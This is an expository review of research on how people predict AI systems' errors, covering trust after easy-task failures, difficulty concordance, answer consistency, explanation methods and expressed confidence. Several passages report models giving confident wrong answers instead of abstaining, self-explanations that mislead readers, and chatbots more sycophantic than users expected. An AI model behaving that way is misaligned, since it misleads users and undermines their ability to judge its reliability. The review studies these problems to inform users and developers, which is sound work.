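Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining failures on easy tasks by 2006. That year, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the other, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, where they could have used the help, and their overall performance suffered.

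The teacher's reasoning is only one possible explanation. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity linked to trust in automated agents, attributes the effect to the salience of errors, which stand out more when the task is easy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses the idea that people expect automation to be perfect, so any error greatly reduces their trust in it. This would fit the predictions about ChatGPT, 43% of which were exactly 100%. But neither idea explains why a correct answer to a hard problem raised people's estimates more than a correct answer to an easy one.

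In a more recent experiment, whether an AI tool failed on easy or hard tasks had no clear effect on how much people used it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts, either at the simplest diagrams or at the most complex ones.

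Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was set at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price instead of their bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them. For example, someone who thought the tool had a 60% chance of success and didn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

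The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

Even the number of errors had little effect on the bids. If participants were indifferent to risk, their bids imply that they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations. One reason may be that participants had to write their own descriptions for the tool and weren't sure they could do this well. Four additional errors lowered bids by only 6 cents, so changing which diagrams the tool got wrong was unlikely to have a large effect.

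Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy errors may affect what people believe about a tool without affecting what they will pay to use it. Participants who saw easy errors lowered their ratings of how useful AI is to them more than those who saw hard errors (p = 0.036). But they were rating statements about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", not predicting what the tool would do. The difference between belief and use also can't be the whole explanation, because easy errors changed how often people followed the aid in the 2006 experiments, and strange errors changed how many parents chose Dewey.

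Participants also saw different amounts of evidence. In the belief experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, they learned about one easy or one hard problem. Those who bid on the diagram tool had seen all ten attempts, and the simple item response formula gives a different result for a complete set. Suppose the teacher sets both problems, and the pupil fails the easy one and solves the hard one. A strong pupil would do this 1.3% of the time (5% × 27%), and a weak pupil equally often (27% × 5%), so the result doesn't help the teacher tell which pupil she has. The same is true if the pupil solves the easy problem and fails the hard one. When everyone attempts the same problems, the formula's estimate of ability depends only on how many answers are correct, not on which ones.

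A participant who reasoned this way would have bid the same after three easy errors as after three hard ones. The researchers also showed everyone a summary of the demonstrations, including the percentage of errors, which may have drawn attention to the total. By the same logic, salience would explain why people in the first 2006 experiment trusted an aid less when it missed easy targets than when it missed as many difficult ones, but ability estimates alone would not.

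The average bid may also hide what people learned. Participants bid on two easy diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less on those than on hard ones, and someone who had seen the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Their average bids could be equal even if both had learned exactly where the tool fails.

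The pattern was easy to notice because the demonstrations ran from the simplest diagram to the most complex, or the reverse. Anthis and colleagues think this may be why errors on easy tasks did not put people off. They point out that a calculator is nothing like a person, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't use language, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. They propose testing this by tying the errors to something less obvious than difficulty, such as unusual characters in the labels, or by making the errors random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce use more than a clear one that runs against people's expectations.

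## What one answer from a language model leads people to expect of the next

People use general-purpose language models for many tasks, from answering tax questions to writing poems, so they can't test a model on every question beforehand. Instead, they try a few and infer from the answers how the model will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function.

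### Beliefs before and after one answer

Vafa and colleagues write the function as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks that developers use to test language models, in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic.

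When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing a model's answer to one question usually didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. For example, a correct answer about a TV sitcom gives people little reason to revise their estimate of how well a model does arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and chose most of the later pairs from those it rated most likely to do so. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

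The researchers tested BERT on the last 492 examples, where it reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.81. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure of discrimination. A formula that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. The content of the questions therefore helps to predict what people will infer. But the researchers drew the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's predictions, so BERT would probably do worse on ordinary pairs.

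Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than correct ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about color would rarely change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would change them more often. This fits human projection. One participant explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

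*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found more spillover, with people carrying their expectations of an AI from one task to another as if they had a single overall impression of it. Both results could be true, because people may need more than one answer to form such an impression.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as a sum over all questions x:

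human-deployed performance = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the chance that a person asks model f question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose someone uses a model to write letters 80% of the time and to do sums 20% of the time. If it gets 90% of the letters and 50% of the sums right, its human-deployed performance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%.

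The researchers give an example with two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries both models might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics.

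Suppose this user has ten questions of each kind. She gives the first model the ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She gives the second model all thirty, and it gets twenty right. The second model's human-deployed performance is 67%, compared with 100% for the first, even though it can answer every question the first can.

The second model also gave her ten more correct answers. If she loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a correct one, they offset its ten errors, and the two models are equally useful to her. With the payoffs of the assembly-line game, she would gain 4 cents for each correct answer and lose 16 for each wrong one, so she would earn 40 cents with the first model and lose 80 cents with the second. Human-deployed performance is an average, so it doesn't reflect how many questions a model answers or how much harm its errors do.

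Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any two models where one gets right everything that the other does. In their proof, a hypothetical person gives the better model a question it fails and the weaker model one it can answer. The proof doesn't show how often the reversal happens. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

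### GPT-4 at low and high stakes

To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on 500 random pairs of questions. They used BERT to estimate how likely people would think a model was to get the second question right after seeing its first answer, and compared this estimate with whether the model did get it right. If the estimate is b, a correct answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α(1 − b). They divided the total by the highest possible total, so scores run from 0 to 1.

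The weight α is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. It corresponds to a break-even threshold of α/(1 + α), which the researchers call the deployment threshold. The threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives the scores of four of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
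| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models at the 50% threshold but worst at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. They illustrate this with Llama-2 (70B), which calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. People who had seen its correct answer to the first question became more confident that it would answer the second correctly.

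The reversal at the 99% threshold is small, with only 0.013 between the best and worst scores, and the published table gives no margins of error. Scores at this threshold depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. They imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 63% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about a 61% chance on those it got wrong.

A person who required 99% confidence would not use either model at those levels. The score depends on how strongly people believe something, not on what they then decide to do, so it doesn't show that cautious people would get worse results from GPT-4.

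GPT-4's larger lead at the 50% threshold may mostly reflect its accuracy. Suppose people gave every answer from every model a 62% chance of being right. Their predictions would score 0.56 for a model that was right 75% of the time and 0.48 for one that was right 40% of the time. This difference is close to the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca, even though these people would have no idea which questions either model could answer.

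The beliefs are also estimates. Participants judged an unnamed model, and the researchers used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would have believed after seeing each real model's answer. Estimated confidence rises after correct answers, so people would also have more confidence in a model that is usually right on the questions it gets wrong, unless its earlier answers give them some warning. This may be a problem for users, but the experiment did not observe anyone deciding when to use GPT-4.

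A smaller experiment by Vafa and colleagues used people's actual beliefs. Participants judged 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had answered. When a person had answered, the next answer was correct more often when participants were more confident that it would be. This relationship was less clear for language models. The experiment is more direct evidence that people generalize better about other people than about AI, but it covered only two kinds of question, and the human answers came from 15 people.

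All eight models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed since. Anthis and colleagues found a hint of this in their experiment with the diagram tool. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

### Difficulty concordance and unanswered questions

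If models reliably succeeded on the questions people find easy, users could avoid many errors by asking only those. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether this works in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and text transformations such as reformatting a list. They worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

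The researchers rated the difficulty of every question on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how often people thought a typical person would fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" into "fee" is rated about 18, and "ngiotuq" into "quoting" about 50.

Difficulty concordance is high when a model's success rate drops sharply from high to low as questions get harder. A perfectly concordant model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Concordance is a stricter measure than correlation. If a model's success rate falls steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 60% on the hardest, difficulty and success are strongly correlated, but there is no level of difficulty below which a user can safely skip checking the answers.

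Zhou and colleagues found that models were generally right less often on harder questions but also failed on easy ones. None of the LLaMA models answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and science was the only subject with a range of easy questions on which it made almost no errors. Models trained to follow instructions or to please human raters were right more often than the original versions, but their accuracy followed question difficulty less closely.

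ChatGPT 3.5, by contrast, missed about a fifth of Dreyfuss and Raux's math problems at every level of difficulty. The results may differ because those problems, which came from a test for schoolchildren, covered a fairly narrow range of difficulty, while Zhou and colleagues' additions ranged from one-digit to 100-digit numbers.

A model can also help its users by not answering when it is likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals, evasions and irrelevant text as avoidance. Early models avoided many questions, often by producing irrelevant text, which a user could easily notice. Later models avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. The models also did not consistently avoid hard questions more than easy ones, so a user could not take an answer as a sign that the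 model was able to handle the question.

The researchers then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, with "unsure" as an option. People often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognized as hard. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so specialists checking answers in their own field might do better.

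Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, proposes restoring avoidance by having a model reply "I don't know" whenever its estimated confidence falls below a set level, such as 80%. She also wants to judge such rules by whether they make easy questions safe, as well as by how much they raise overall accuracy.

### Whether newer models fail where people do

In 2022, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between models' performance and human difficulty might shrink over time. The 32 models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, and none uses long reasoning or external tools. The researchers say in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, that the problems remained in two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet,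 but they give no figures.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often struggle with the same problems as people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts. People were right 82.5% of the time on questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on questions it got wrong. Across all the models in the study, the correlation between models' and people's accuracy on each question was 0.67.

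*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and small language models understood computer code with deliberately confusing wording or structure. The reasoning models' accuracy correlated with people's, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.47. For models without reasoning training, the correlation was close to zero. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 46 language models with 142 people on questions about cause and effect and found that the models and the people made similar errors.

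Stronger models may also make mistakes that look more human. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examined wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. A statistical classifier could distinguish human errors from weaker models' errors more easily than from stronger models' errors. The comparison used two models at different levels of reasoning effort and included only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made mistakes.

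These results are encouraging for users who rely on human projection, but they come from tasks on which people and models both make many errors. They also compare people's errors with models' errors, and don't test whether people can predict the models' answers. A model could make errors on the same questions as people and still surprise its users if they misjudge which questions people find hard or expect too much of the model overall.

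Other evidence suggests that the old problems persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", because they do well on difficult tests but fail some basic tasks. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question was about. The models asked for clarification on only 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of all wrong answers, 75% expressed no doubt. This study tested missing information rather than difficulty, so it doesn't repeat the 2024 test, but its models also gave users little warning of errors.

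Predicting whether a model's answer will be right is easier when the model is more accurate. Someone who gives every answer the model's average chance of being right has a Brier score of 0.24 if that chance is 60%, but about 0.05 if it is 95% (lower scores are better). This person still can't tell which answers are wrong, though, and people take longer to learn to predict errors when errors are rarer.

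### Consistency across questions and repeated attempts

More capable models may also be easier to predict because their answers to related questions agree. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities and decisions.

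The researchers then tried to explain all the outputs for a case with a single number between 0 and 1, which they call the model's belief. For example, if a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 15%, it should recommend a test when told to test above 10%, but not when told to test above 20%. It should also make the same choices when the instructions describe the same stakes as a bet or in terms of how bad each of two kinds of error would be.

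To test this, the researchers inferred the number from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a generalized version of the AUROC. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions often changed with the wording. For the most capable models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that they got from all the other outputs together.

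Smolin and Wilder made these predictions with a statistical model, and a person might not do as well. They also predicted what a language model would answer, not whether the answer was right, so a language model that always overestimated the risk of kidney disease could still score highly for predictability.

Even a consistent model can give different answers when asked again. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out several lines of reasoning about the same case and then state a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A user who starts a new conversation may therefore get a noticeably different estimate.

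Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from variation between its answers to the same question. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times. A model that picks the same wrong option every time is making a systematic error, and someone who has seen it once can expect it again. If the model picks different options, part of its error is random, and its past answers are a less reliable guide to the next one.

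The random share was larger on questions where models reasoned longer. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share tended to grow with model size, but the trend was noisy.

A larger random share of error does not always make a model less predictable overall, because its total error may be smaller. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 30% is random, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 60% is random. The random error is 0.12 for the small model and 0.06 for the large one. The large model therefore varies less from one attempt to the next, but its past mistakes are less useful for predicting new ones.

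Users can predict an agent's failures more easily if it fails on the same tasks each time. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy as one that has a 50% chance on every task. Experience can teach a user to predict the first agent perfectly, but it won't help with the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines this consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well their stated confidence matches their results to give an overall reliability score. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly.

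## Whether explanations and stated confidence make a system easier to predict

Users can learn about a system from its successes and failures. A developer can also show them the reasons for an output, the system's confidence in it, or part of the calculation behind it. Researchers test whether this information helps by comparing how well people predict the system with and without it.

### How a test isolates the effect of an explanation

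In a forward simulation test, researchers can add explanations to the examples that some participants study in the learning phase. If these participants do better than the others in the prediction phase, the explanations taught them something about the system.

Researchers often have to hide explanations during the prediction phase, because an explanation can give the answer away. LIME, for example, approximates a model's behavior near a single input with a weighted sum. For a film review, it lists the five most influential words, their weights and the output they add up to. People can read the answer from that total without understanding the model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation containing only the output in coded form would earn a perfect score on a prediction test.

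Hase and Bansal explained only the learning examples in their forward test. In their counterfactual test, participants could keep the explanation in view because it concerned only the original input.

Hiding explanations during the test makes it harder on people's memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the learning examples and assigned different people to each condition. Hase and Bansal instead tested everyone first without explanations and then with them. With a fixed order, people may improve just because they see the same cases twice.

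### Feedback and explanations for a model that answers questions about pictures

In an early experiment, feedback helped people predict a model's behavior but explanations did not. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied Vicki, a model that answered questions about images. Each of the 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", asked about 100 different images. Some predicted whether Vicki would be right, and others predicted which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give.

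During the first 50 images, some workers learned after each prediction what Vicki had done. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. The table compares the two groups with a simple strategy that needs no knowledge of the image.

| Task | Simple strategy | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether Vicki is right | 58% (always say "right") | 63% | 76% |
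| Predict Vicki's exact answer | 31% (its usual answer to that question) | 21% | 51% |

Workers who received feedback noticed patterns in Vicki's answers. Vicki usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the image showed, and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. Another showed which words and parts of the image Vicki gave most weight to. The third was a heatmap, made with Grad-CAM, of the image areas that contributed most to Vicki's top answer. None of them significantly changed how well workers predicted Vicki, whether or not the workers also received feedback.

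The confidence chart contained little information about when Vicki would fail. A small neural network trained to predict failures from Vicki's five highest confidence values was right only 61% of the time, barely better than always predicting that Vicki would be right. A network given Vicki's values for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so the chart left out most of the useful signs of failure.

Explanations can also suggest patterns that aren't there, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed when they tried the tasks themselves. They did not test whether better predictions led to better decisions.

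### Five ways to explain a classifier

Hase and Bansal had participants predict the outputs of two small neural networks, and compared LIME with four other explanation methods. Anchor gives a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the output, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows the stored example that the network treats as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The composite method combines LIME with these three.

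LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the network that classified personal records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18, but didn't help on forward tests. No other improvement was statistically significant, and combining the methods brought no clear benefit.

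The study spread 39 test sessions over ten combinations of method and data, so it could easily have missed moderate effects. The two positive results are also uncertain, because the study reported 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

One of the film reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The network had labeled the review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that label. The changed review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", and several other words were different. The rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no way to tell that the label would become negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this review were correct after participants had seen an explanation.

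Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions, and the composite explanations were among the highest rated. Developers who choose explanations based on users' ratings may therefore choose ones that don't help people predict the system. Like Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Hase and Bansal did not measure decisions.

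### When heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues found larger benefits in some tasks and none in others. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, analyzed about 240 in each of three experiments. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps made by one of six methods while studying. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case any picture made people pay closer attention.

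The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, leaves of one plant family from leaves of another, and red foxes from kit foxes. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the groups over the three tests. SmoothGrad and Saliency are two of the heatmap methods.

| Images | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
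| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% | 60% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Someone who sees the heatmap fall on the snow can work this out quickly. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for the huskies, and SmoothGrad and Saliency did so for the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

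Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image influence a classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap highlights the ears, for example, a participant still doesn't know whether the classifier is using their shape, size or color. The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two kinds of image looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But they tested only three pairs of categories, which also differed in other ways. For instance, they chose the fox images so that half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, but did not do this for the leaf images.

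Developers often judge heatmaps by their faithfulness, meaning how well they identify the pixels that affect the output. Faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful. As in the two earlier studies, participants made predictions about the classifier but did not use it to make decisions.

### Apartment prices and a model with visible workings

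In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants could see these fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the model's final prediction.

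In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten New York apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the person's guess about it and e the person's own estimate, the researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − g|

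deviation = |m − e|

A low simulation error means the person can predict the model's output, and a low deviation means the person follows it. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the first ten new apartments, so differences between the groups could come only from how the model was presented.

People who saw how the two-feature model worked predicted it best. Those who saw how the eight-feature model worked did worse than the other groups, including people who weren't shown how the model worked. Showing more of a model can therefore make it harder to predict if there is too much to take in.

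Better predictions did not lead to better decisions. Participants who could see the simple model's workings followed it no more closely than participants who used the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

People who could see the model's calculation corrected one kind of error less than people who could not. The model overvalued the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added the full amount for every bathroom. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave the same result.

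Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the apartment's odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared among participants who were shown a note saying that the apartment was unusual.

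These results are consistent with a difference between predicting a model's output and predicting whether that output is correct. Participants could use the visible amounts to work out the model's estimate for a three-bathroom apartment. To predict that the estimate would be wrong, they also had to notice that few buyers would pay full price for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom home.

### Language models that explain themselves

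A language model can explain an answer by writing out its reasoning beforehand, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards. These explanations don't necessarily describe the process that produced the answer, but they could still help people predict the model's next answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example of a misleading explanation. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it was not.

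To measure how often this happens, the researchers used language models to write follow-up questions. Crowd workers then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared that with the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions, the implied and actual answers matched about 80% of the time. They matched slightly more often for GPT-4 (81% and 84%) than for GPT-3.5 (both 77%), and whether the model explained itself before or after answering made little difference.

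The content of the explanations did affect this result. When a model had to justify the answer it had not chosen, the share of matches fell from 83% to 38%. But people could not identify reliable explanations by how plausible they seemed, because the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and its share of matches was close to zero. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the models predictable.

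The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The crowd workers also had to reason strictly from the explanation and could skip questions it did not cover, whereas users would predict the model by whatever means they liked.

In a counterfactual test by Hong and Roth, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. They raised average confidence much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

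The small gain may be partly due to a second look at the same questions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up question included extra background facts, but did not rise on average when language models had written the follow-up freely.

Participants' notes show when explanations helped and when they misled. One explanation mentioned a program that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. This comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer about police officers, but it convinced a participant that GPT-4 would call their work dangerous, and the participant abandoned a correct prediction.

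Because experiments with people are slow, researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth's results suggest that this can greatly overstate the benefit of explanations. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and by about 15 when a stronger one did, compared with 2 for people. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanations.

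The benefit may also depend on the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual tests from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. They found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. An explanation of how a model approaches a task may apply to the next case, but a list of facts about Casablanca is little help in predicting what the model will write about Lisbon.

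The results above on how well people predict models come from studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models may describe their reasoning more reliably, but to show that this helps people predict their behavior, an experiment would have to compare people's predictions with and without those descriptions.

### Explanation length and expressed confidence

Users often want to know whether a model's answer is correct, rather than what the model will say next. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Participants saw questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

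People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct (the calibration gap). Their confidence was also a less reliable guide to which answers were correct than the models' internal confidence was (the discrimination gap). Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

This can affect decisions. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and a user should accept only answers that are more than 80% likely to be correct. If a short explanation leaves her 75% confident, she will rightly reject the answer. If a longer explanation raises her confidence to 85%, she will accept it, although nothing about the answer has changed.

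Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers came with expressions of doubt. Both gaps narrowed. A phrase such as "I am not sure" gave people information about the particular answer, which a longer explanation did not.

Such wording helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is informative. GPT-4.1's confidence in the placement decisions described earlier was far too high and barely distinguished right decisions from wrong ones, so putting it into words would have misled users. The bar chart of Vicki's confidence was similarly uninformative.

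### Predicting a chatbot's traits from its instructions

People who write instructions for a chatbot have to predict its behavior before seeing it. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before chatting with it, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales between opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic or honest and sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

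The researchers compared these ratings with scores from inside the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To find a direction for empathy, for example, they had the model respond to the same situations under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. They averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. If b is the resulting list of numbers and a is the list of activations at the end of a participant's instructions, the score is

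s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

A high score means the instructions push the model's activations in the direction linked to empathy. The researchers rescaled the scores to make them comparable across traits.

Participants expected more of most desirable traits than the scores indicated and less of some others.

| Participants' ratings compared with the scores | Traits |
|---|---|
| Clearly too high | empathetic, encouraging, truthful, honest, funny, casual |
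| Slightly too high | antisocial |
| No significant difference | unempathetic, social, discouraging, hallucinatory (inclined to make things up) |
| Slightly too low | respectful |
| Clearly too low | serious, sycophantic, formal |

The largest error was for "serious". The researchers left out "toxic" because no chatbot scored above zero on it. They describe the pattern as an optimism bias. This fits the results for honesty and sycophancy, but participants also slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be.

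On all 15 traits, people who gave higher ratings tended to have chatbots with higher scores, and for empathy the correlation was 0.68. Participants' ratings therefore reflected differences between chatbots fairly well (discrimination) but matched the actual scores poorly (calibration).

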